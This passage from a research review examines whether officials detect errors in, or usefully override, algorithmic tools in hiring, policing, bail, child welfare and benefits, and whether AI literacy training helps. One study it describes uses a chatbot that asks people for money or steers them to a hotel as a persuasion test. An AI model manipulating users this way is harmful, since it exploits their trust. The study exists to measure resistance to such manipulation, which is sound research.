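The professionals followed the fair and generic systems equally often, but neither very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even so, the advice changed who got the job or loan. Professionals without AI advice tended to prefer women. That preference disappeared with the fair system, while those using the generic system discriminated against women.

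EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that, but it doesn't show that people failed to notice the bias, because the researchers had told them about it. Most participants would have earned more by following either system completely than by choosing for themselves, so a professional who followed the discriminatory system may have decided that the money mattered more than fairness. In follow-up interviews, the 13 participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A benefits officer has no such financial incentive and works under a legal duty not to discriminate, so the result may not carry over to public offices.

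Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the low use of advice to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software. They add that professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own prejudices. But their analysis found that personal preferences influenced choices about as much with either system as with none. The professionals seem to have acted on prejudices they already had rather than used the AI to justify them.

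Police officers also tend to keep their own opinion. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch officers online scenarios of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offender's escape route and recommended one of two places to wait. The researchers varied whether the recommendation matched what an experienced officer would expect, and whether it came with an explanation. Across 294 decisions, the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional judgement more than those that went against it. Explanations made no difference to whether officers trusted or followed the recommendations.

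Selten and colleagues take this as a sign that officers can correct a faulty system but that it will be hard for a good system to correct officers' mistakes. Both are plausible, but the experiment can't show which is more common because the offenders were fictional and neither place was the right one.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared how retired police officers and members of the public used a predictive policing tool. Explanations that combined text and pictures increased the officers' trust in the tool without improving their decisions. No type of explanation helped either group judge how much to trust the tool.

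### Three Dutch experiments on a teacher's contract

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested automation bias and selective adherence. Participants imagined they sat on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short comment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half of them that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that human consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst comment, so participants had to choose which to believe.

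Most believed the comment. These are the shares who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score:

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, which they define as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert. They are right by that definition, and the civil servants were even warier of the algorithm than of the consultants. But the result is weak evidence of how well people detect errors. If the score really was 95% accurate, the participants who ignored it may often have dismissed the wrong teacher.

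To test selective adherence, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, for half the participants in the second and third experiments. Among 792 members of the public of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had that name, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The evidence is modest because the difference is significant only on a one-sided test, although the researchers had registered their prediction beforehand. Most of the gap came from participants who thought consultants had written the score, of whom 12.9% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 6.2% when she had the Dutch one. Among those who thought the score came from an algorithm, the dismissal rates were 11.6% and 10.6%. The sample was too small to show whether the two groups differed, but a one-point gap is weak support for the idea that people use algorithms in particular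 to confirm a prejudice.

The civil servants did the opposite: 5.0% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name, and 8.3% dismissed the one with the Dutch name. A month earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that took nationality into account. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms trusted the algorithm about as much as the consultants.

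Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that some may have given the answer that looked best, especially as the invitation came from a panel linked to the government. Either way, a survey taken a month after the government fell can't show how officials behave in an ordinary year.

### Wrong scores on a real hotline

The best evidence that operators can catch errors comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. A glitch in the screening tool's first year or so caused database queries to sometimes return zero for families that had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the scores staff saw from August 2016, when the tool arrived, to December 2017 with recalculated scores that they should have seen. The analysis covers 11,802 calls, and decisions from January 2015 to July 2016 show how staff worked without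 a score. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Staff overrode 34% of all the tool's flags for mandatory investigation and 43% of those it had raised by mistake, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They could tell wrong flags from right ones to some extent, but still investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. If a case should have been marked for mandatory investigation, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. The investigators who visited the families also found more cases that needed help among those with underestimated scores, which suggests the staff had good reason to worry.

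However, staff investigated cases with overestimated scores about as often as those with correct scores, except at the top of the scale. They may have been better at spotting danger than false alarms. They may also have thought that an unnecessary visit mattered less than missing a child in danger.

The paper suggests that the staff caught so many errors because they had heard the call themselves and could open the full records, which still contained the history missing from the score. They had also learned to screen calls before the county had a score. The paper raises the question of whether people hired later, who had always worked with the score, would do as well.

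The study doesn't show whether staff thought a particular score was wrong or had paid little attention to it. They did pay some attention, because after the tool arrived, the county investigated 71% of the cases that truly belonged in the mandatory group, up from 58%. But they don't seem to have found the glitch, though according to the paper they might have if the screen had shown the data behind each score. So staff could correct many individual cases while the glitch kept producing wrong scores. This fits the argument that someone other than the operator must monitor the system as a whole.

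### Faces in a crowd

For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), Fussey and Murray observed six of the force's test deployments of live facial recognition. They sat in the control rooms where officers compared each match with the watchlist picture and decided whether to send colleagues to stop the person.

Of the 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could analyse, officers rejected 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had matched 14 wrongly and eight correctly.

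If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers caught 16 of at least 30 errors, or at most 53%. The share may be lower because nobody checked the people the officers let go, and some of the 16 may have been on the watchlist. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the wrongful override rate.

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene" and found that officers judged matches inconsistently. An officer who thinks a quick identity check is a minor imposition may stop someone even when the match looks doubtful. In that case, the 14 mistaken stops reflect a choice about whose time and privacy to risk, and better skill at spotting wrong matches would not have prevented all of them.

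The technology has improved since then, and only ten of the force's live alerts in 2024–25 were false. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group that opposes the technology, said that the force had scanned more than 3 million people in the past year. Ten false alerts are too few to reliably estimate how often officers notice a false alert, even if the force recorded what officers thought of each one. Officers also get little practice at spotting errors, because they would see about 200 genuine alerts for every false one.

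### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what participants could use to spot an error, and in whether the researchers knew the right answer.

| Study | Participants | Task | Possible sign of an error | Right answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | Benefits caseworkers | Test questions | Their own knowledge of the rules | Yes |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Hiring and banking professionals | Paid game | A warning about the system | Performance yes, fairness disputed |
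| Selten and colleagues | Serving police officers | Realistic scenarios | Their professional judgement | No |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | The public and civil servants | Invented personnel decision | A comment beside the score | No |
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | Hotline staff | Their normal work | The call and the full records | Only the score the tool should have shown |
| Fussey and Murray | Police officers | Live operations | Two pictures of a face | Only for people whom officers stopped |

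People resisted the output most when the evidence against it was easy to see. Participants imagining themselves as school board members saw a contradictory comment next to the score, and around nine in ten rejected the score, either following the comment or making some other choice. The hotline staff had to look for contrary evidence in a conversation or a file, and they caught fewer than half of the wrong mandatory flags. The SNAP caseworkers had only their memory to check against and caught hardly any of the wrong outputs.

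The facial recognition trial is an exception. Officers had both pictures in front of them and still sent colleagues after 14 people whom the system had matched wrongly. Comparing two strangers' faces is hard, and the officers had to decide before the person walked away.

Expertise explains less of these results than one might expect. In the Dutch experiments, the civil servants behaved differently from the public, but they had also just lived through the scandal. They were older too, at 55 on average against 47, and only 28.5% were women. Nor were they experts in the task, since they came from ministries, town halls, water boards and the police, and ordinary citizens can sit on Dutch school boards. The professionals in the Commission's experiment worked in hiring and lending, but probably had no experience of predicting how fast a stranger could add.

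The evidence on experts who did know the work is mixed. Dutch police officers trusted their own judgement, whether it was right or wrong. The SNAP caseworkers had an average of four years in the job, but each covered a dozen or more programmes, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material in the test. Allegheny's staff were experienced in the specific decision they had to make, and they also had information that the score lacked. No study separates these two advantages, so their success should not be credited to experience alone.

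The type of judgement may also matter. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that researchers have mostly found automation bias in cockpits and clinics, where the machine reports on something that is already true or false, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even a good system is often wrong. The SNAP trial fits the pattern for automation bias, and the Commission's experiment fits the pattern for algorithm aversion. Public officials make both kinds of judgement. For example, a custody officer can check whether a conviction on the screen belongs to the suspect, but not whether the suspect will offend again.

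None of these studies deliberately varied how much time people had. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on the machine. That makes it risky to apply Allegheny's result to an office where staff have less time to open the file.

### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would test officials during their normal work, with their usual caseload and records. Researchers would insert test cases in which the system's output is known to be wrong, at about the system's real error rate, so that officials don't check more carefully than usual.

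Researchers should randomly assign which officials see a wrong output and which see the right one for the same case. They should also randomize whether the file contains evidence of the error, and whether the official has the usual time or twice as much. They could then see which of these helps people notice errors. They should also measure how often officials wrongly override the system, and include a group that works without it, as in Colorado, to show how many cases people would have got right anyway.

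To measure the share of wrong outputs that operators notice to within five percentage points either way, researchers need about 385 wrong outputs. A system that is 98% accurate would have to process more than 19,000 cases to make that many mistakes. If researchers planted errors deliberately, they could compare two conditions with about 100 wrong outputs in each, enough to tell a detection rate of 40% from one of 60%. They would need more if a few officials handled most of these outputs, since one careless person could distort the result.

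Planting errors in live child-protection work could hurt someone. Researchers could instead use closed cases made to look new, or have a second team check every case with a planted error before anyone acts on it. Staff would have to know such tests take place, though not when. Some would probably be more careful as a result, so the study would measure how staff perform when they know someone may be checking.

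The study would also have to use only errors that everyone can recognise, such as a record that belongs to another person or a rule the software has misquoted. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that people disagree about what a fair hiring decision is, so there may be no agreed answer to judge the overseer against. It concludes that, for now, proving automation bias would depend on expert testimony. A test with planted errors could show that a caseworker misses a stranger's conviction in a client's file, but not whether the caseworker was right to think that a mother deserved another chance.

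## Do overrides make decisions better or fairer?

Researchers can plant errors to test whether officials notice a wrong output. To learn whether overrides help, researchers have to follow real cases and find out what happened to the people in them, but often they can't tell whether a different decision would have turned out better.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and a judge detains 12 of them. The court can't find out whether those 12 would have missed a hearing or been arrested again if released. If the tool recommends detaining another 100 and the judge frees 54, the court soon learns how many of those 54 did either. A court that relied only on observed outcomes would therefore see all the mistakes of its lenient judges but few of the mistakes of its harsh ones.

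### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Those override rates come from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided there between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. Because the tool recommended release in most cases, more than half of the overrides were harsh.

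The law let these judges consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so there was one agreed measure of a good decision. But the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have behaved if released or that all of them would have offended.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a certain level, so their cases show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge was quite lenient enough, they extended the trend across judges to the point where everyone would be released. They then compared each judge's released defendants with those the tool would have picked if it had released the same share.

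Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool. Their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

According to the paper, the misconduct rate among released defendants would fall from 15.9% to 14.7% if the court released everybody. But more people would misbehave in total. The court released 83% of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants were released and then misbehaved. If it released everybody, that number would rise to nearly 15.

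The other 10% of judges outperformed the tool. They did not override it noticeably more or less often than their colleagues, and they had no more experience, but they were less likely to be former police officers. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the tool lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance than the weaker ones to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race.

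The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the skilled 10%, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, so a chief judge could not use them to limit overrides to that group.

This is the strongest evidence from a working court for narrow discretion, but the judges had little chance to learn anything beyond the information the tool already used. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant a question. The result applies well to officials who override a tool based on documents alone, but less well to a custody officer who has spent an hour with the suspect.

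### Young offenders in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders with scores just above and just below the cut-off, who differed little except in the recommendation they received. Those on the lenient side were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the offenders for whom the tool recommended one.

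The tool had little clear overall benefit. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, which left total incarceration about the same. If the tool had helped judges identify dangerous offenders, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

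One reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so being young raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The chance of incarceration for young offenders rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

This is the omitted payoff bias that Ludwig and Mullainathan describe. Many of these overrides would be classed as mistakes in a study that counted only reoffending. In the published 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for young people. A legislature should decide whether that trade-off is a good one.

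Virginia's data have a gap too, because people in prison have little opportunity to reoffend outside it. Stevenson and Doleac helped fill this gap by comparing people just above and below the cut-off. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so prison is unlikely to have cancelled out the tool's benefits by making people more likely to reoffend. They also found that reoffending is hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, prediction explained less than 3% of the variation in it, so following the tool in every case might have achieved less than its supporters hoped.

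### Showing the score in some cases and not others

A randomised trial can test whether officials decide better when they can see the system's output, which is a slightly different question. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which, according to the paper, made it essentially random which cases came with a risk score. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return.

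As usual, nobody knows how the people in the trial who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two groups can still be compared because they were randomly assigned. Let B be the share of people the judge requires to pay bail, and F the share who misbehave after the judge releases them without bail. Let m be the share who would misbehave if the judge released everyone without bail.

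The judge can make two kinds of error. Releasing someone who misbehaves happens in a share F of cases. The judge correctly requires bail from m − F, so the share who pay bail needlessly is B − (m − F). Together the errors come to

B + 2F − m.

Nobody can observe m, the share of people who would misbehave if released without bail. But because chance decided which cases came with a score, m should be the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's errors are subtracted from the other's. Suppose the judge requires bail from 25 people in 100 in each group, and 15 of those released misbehave without the score but only 12 with it. Errors then fall by six per 100, because three bail orders move from people who would have behaved to people who wouldn't, and each move corrects two errors.

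In 1,891 first arrests in Wisconsin, the judge agreed with the tool about 6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the researchers detected no reduction in errors. Following the tool automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have behaved without it.

The Wisconsin study tested something different from the study in the mid-Atlantic city, where the tool beat most judges, so the results need not conflict. Angelova and colleagues compared how well the tool and the judges ranked defendants by risk, and let the tool release as many people as each judge did. The Wisconsin researchers applied the tool's own recommendations, which called for bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge. A tool can rank people well and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. If the cut-off is wrong, managers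 should move it rather than rely on judges to override the tool case by case.

The Wisconsin result is also provisional. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from a trial that involved only one judge, and they present the analysis as an illustration of their method.

A larger trial covers 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges never met the defendant at this stage and worked from the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal records they looked up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of all cases without a score, the judge imposed cash bail although the tool would have recommended release. When judges could see the score, that share fell to 46.1%, but they still rejected about seven in ten of the tool's recommendations to release.

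Judges who required bail when the tool would have released the defendant may sometimes have seen a danger that the tool missed. Among defendants in the group without a score whom the tool would have released, 14.0% of those who had to pay bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom the judge released. However, bail can also change how people behave, for example by keeping them in jail, and nobody can see how the same people would have acted without it.

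Imai and colleagues see this as a fault in risk scores generally. A score predicts what will happen if the official does nothing, but the official needs to know what difference acting would make. They divide defendants into four types: those who would stay out of trouble with or without bail, those who would offend either way, those who would offend only without bail, and those who would offend only with it. A judge who declines to impose bail on a high-risk defendant makes a mistake if bail would have prevented a crime, but not if it would have changed nothing. Nobody can tell from the records which type a particular defendant is, because each defendant receives only one of the two decisions.

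### Children's injuries in Colorado

Hospital records offer a way around the missing outcomes in child protection, because hospitals treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated their families. *Better Together?* describes a trial in a Colorado county that followed 4,681 children through statewide hospital records. For 17 months from November 2020, the trial randomly determined whether the team deciding on a family's case could see a risk score.

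Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, which included preventable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That improvement is modest and only just statistically significant, but it is in the children's outcomes rather than in how often staff agreed with a prediction.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score helped by saving them effort in piecing together a family's history, and that they spent more of the discussion on what had changed at home. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, including those in which staff said they were unsure.

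The staff also had the new allegation, important information that the model did not use at all, and the system was designed for them to override the score. A child with no history might get a low score even when a caller had clearly described sexual abuse and state law required an investigation, while a child with a long history might get a high score over a complaint that did not legally amount to abuse or neglect.

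The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, because that would have been neither legal nor practical. *Better Together?* estimates that staff with the score did better than the score would have done by itself, but this estimate was calculated rather than tested in the trial, unlike the injury result. Injuries are also an imperfect measure of abuse, because many are accidents and a neglected child may never reach a hospital.

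The Colorado result supports leaving the decision with a trained official more strongly than the bail study does. The Colorado teams had a fresh account of the child's situation, discussed it with colleagues and knew exactly what the model left out. The bail judges had a form, and most apparently misread the extra information it gave them. The two results are compatible if the value of an override depends mainly on whether the official has relevant information that the system lacks, and knows how to weigh it.

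### Racial gaps with and without the official

Whether overrides make decisions fairer depends on the baseline for comparison. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared what Allegheny County's hotline staff did with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score.

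| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff prevented the tool from more than doubling the gap, but they hardly narrowed the gap that existed before the tool. At most, the figures show that overrides stopped the gap from widening.

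The same analysis shows how easily findings about accuracy can change. The first version found that the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it. After the county supplied corrected data, the staff were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was more accurate. They add that judging staff by the outcome the tool predicts is like scoring "a player's performance at a game they are not actually playing". The decision to investigate can also affect the outcome used to judge it, because an investigation can lead to a child's removal from home.

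A smaller gap isn't always fairer, either. If Black children in the county really were in greater danger, investigating them at the same rate as white children would leave some of them unprotected. If Black families instead appear in the records more often because neighbours and teachers report them more readily, even a gap of 7 points may be unjust. Allegheny's figures aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because they don't show what happened to the children nobody visited.

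Without the score, teams in Colorado investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, and the researchers could not detect a resulting increase in harm in hospital records. The tool therefore seems to have reduced a racial disparity in staff decisions, whereas in Allegheny staff reduced a disparity in the tool's recommendations. But only about 170 of the children in the Colorado trial were Black, too few to rule out harm.

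Overrides can also introduce unequal treatment if officials are more willing to reject a harsh output for one group than for another. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* looked for this among Allegheny's staff and found no difference between Black and white children that would add to past injustice. Stevenson and Doleac found that in the Virginia courts where judges responded most to the score, judges were more often lenient to white offenders with high scores than to Black offenders with the same scores, and racial gaps in sentencing grew. They found no change in those gaps across the state as a whole.

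Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave, and found that about a third of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city treated them more equally than the tool would have. The judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer. These judges don't fit the defense some people make of inaccurate overrides, that officials give up a little accuracy for fairness.

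### Edited drafts in a benefits office

When software drafts text, officials usually override it by editing the draft. In the Colorado unemployment trial by Magesh and colleagues, eight officials produced 788 sets of follow-up questions, working with the software some weeks and without it in others. They accepted the software's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it entirely.

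Quality reviewers who did not know how each set of questions had been written clearly preferred the edited drafts to the software's own. But the edited drafts were only as good as the questions that officials wrote unaided. An official can therefore improve every draft and still gain nothing from the software, because the effort of correcting a draft replaces the effort of writing one. A manager who saw only the edits might conclude that the officials were an excellent safeguard and miss that the software had not helped them.

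The exceptions were two officials who said that the software often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the questions these two wrote with its help. Without it, their work had been weaker than their colleagues'. Two people are too few to rely on, but their results suggest that such tools may help weaker staff more than experts.

The trial measured the quality of the questions, not whether the right people received benefits. No one sent the questions to the claimants, so nobody knows how they would have answered. The officials also worked without the pressure of a backlog, and even their unaided questions were better than those the state had originally sent.

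### How officials spend a limited number of overrides

In many public services, officials can override a recommendation only if a place is available for the person. For example, a caseworker who thinks a homeless family needs a longer stay than the rules suggest can't provide one if every place is full.

The quota model by Pokharel and colleagues puts a figure on the value of saving an override. Let V(t, k) be the greatest total benefit that an official can expect with t cases and k overrides left. The value of saving one, which is the threshold for using it now, is

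V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1).

With two cases and one override, this threshold is the expected gain from using the override on the second case. If the second family has an even chance of benefiting from an override, and the benefit would average 10 points, the threshold is 5. The official should override for the first family if it would gain 6 points and wait if it would gain 4.

In the model, how often the official overrides depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size. Multiplying every gain by ten also multiplies the threshold by ten, so the official overrides just as often. If a few families would benefit enormously and the rest only slightly, the official should save overrides for those few. If the gains are all similar, there is little reason to wait.

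The paper compares these ideas with placement records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers chose between emergency shelters and transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more stability. They had no algorithm to override, so Pokharel and colleagues reconstructed the caseworkers' usual rule from their past decisions and counted each departure from it as an override.

Caseworkers were less likely to send a family to a shelter when the rule suggested transitional housing if more people than usual had left transitional housing the week before. The odds fell by about 19% for a typical increase in departures. The odds of any override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. That might be because caseworkers were using their overrides early in the week, or equally because harder cases build up over the weekend.

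None of this shows whether the overrides helped, because the records don't show how each family would have fared in the other kind of housing. They do show that the override rate can change because beds have become free, even if the rule and the caseworkers' skill stay the same.

### What a low override rate means

Police in Spain use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a man will attack a woman who has reported him for domestic violence. A 2022 external audit by the non-profit Eticas reported that officers kept the system's score in about 95% of cases. In Poland, job centre advisers changed an algorithm's profile of a jobseeker in fewer than 1% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

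A low override rate can mean that officials approve whatever appears on the screen, or that the outputs were mostly right. It also doesn't show whether officials changed the outputs that were wrong, as with the benefits officer who accepted 98 of 100 flags.

Other evidence can make one explanation more likely. Polish advisers faced obstacles, so their low override rate is weak evidence about the quality of the profiles. With VioGén, the outcome is hard to interpret. If the police protect a woman closely after a high score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked.

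A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. Utah's judges rejected most recommendations to release, and the trial's raw figures don't show whether the judges were right. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' skill did not depend on how often they overrode recommendations.

Officials also override less when they feel exposed to criticism. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. A recommendation can also protect a judge who is lenient since, as Albright suggests, it may reduce the consequences the judge faces for a mistake. A manager who sees the override rate fall should therefore ask what else has changed in the office before attributing the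 fall to the software.

### Testing the overrides themselves

In the most direct experiment, researchers would wait until an official had decided to override the system, randomly apply either the official's decision or the system's output, and compare the results. An employment service could lawfully do this when an adviser and an algorithm recommend different training courses and either would be reasonable. A court could not, because it would have to jail some people whom the judge wanted to free.

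For bail or child protection, researchers could instead randomly assign offices to different rules. Some offices would work without the system, some would use it and override it freely, and others would use it but need a second signature for each override. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the system helps, and comparing the last two would show whether free overrides help. Most studies so far answer only one of these questions.

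A trial should measure the outcome using records that exist whatever the official decides, such as hospital records. Where no such records exist, as with people in jail, the trial needs either a method like the one used in Wisconsin or random assignment of cases to officials who differ in leniency.

Such a study would also have to be large. Researchers would need roughly 3,400 released defendants under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference that Angelova and colleagues estimated, between misconduct rates of about 15.9% and 13.5%. They would need more if whole offices followed the same rule, because cases from one office resemble each other. The interim data from Wisconsin had fewer than 1,000 arrests in each group. Testing whether the effect differs by race would take several times as many cases, especially where one racial group is as small as in Colorado.

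Before starting, the public body would have to say what counts as a better decision. In Virginia, that would have meant deciding how much a young offender's age should reduce the sentence, and how much more reoffending would be acceptable in return. Otherwise, each side can choose the measure that suits it after seeing the results.

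## Does training make operators better at judging outputs?

Training is the obvious remedy when operators miss errors and override correct outputs, but it can mean three different things. Tool instruction teaches staff how to use the software, including where a score appears and what it predicts. AI literacy training covers how AI works in general and why a fluent answer may still be wrong. In error practice, operators review cases from the system they use, some with wrong outputs, and are then told which errors they missed.

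In the case of the hungry six-year-old, tool instruction would teach the caseworker that the screen shows the highest score in the household. AI literacy training would add that a model can repeat the biases in old records. Only error practice would show whether the caseworker notices that the score of 18 belongs to the boy's sister. A public body can meet most of its legal duties on training without offering any error practice.

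### Lessons on how AI works

The case for AI literacy training is that people rely on AI too much because they misunderstand it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that users are often unaware of how a language model's outputs can be flawed, and that a published accuracy figure may mean little to them. This is plausible, but trials of such training have had mixed results.

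Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly chose some high school seniors to read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but the students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations. The same result in a public body would be worse than no training, because it would raise the wrongful override rate without raising the detection rate.

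A longer lesson with some practice did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils discussed common faults in AI answers, then worked in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information.

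Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. Their final answers were modestly better. However, the school assigned whole classes to the workshop, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand, and the study didn't test whether the effect lasted. The workshop also left out checking facts against outside sources, which is much of what a benefits officer would have to do.

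The pupils filled in questionnaires about AI and about how they monitor their own thinking, but their answers did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. A public body that asks staff how well they understand AI may therefore learn little about how they handle a wrong output. People who know more about AI may even be worse at judging their own performance. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their performance more than others did.

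Some lessons make people harder to persuade, which is a different skill from finding errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had American adults play the part of a language model in training, while a control group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for money or steered them towards a particular hotel. Those who had done the exercise had 42% lower odds of going along with it than the control group. But they also seemed to agree less often when the request was for a genuine charity, so part of the effect may have been a general reluctance to follow AI.

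### Physicians with 20 hours of training

One of the few trials with trained professionals comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

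Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

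The trial shows that people who have taken a fairly long AI literacy course are still vulnerable to wrong advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it made them less vulnerable. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, which would mean the training had no effect, or they might have lost 28, which would mean it halved the loss. To find out, researchers would need to compare four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with and without wrong advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a companion trial with 60 physicians, but that trial tested the effect of having a language model at all, and its participants had all been trained in AI too.

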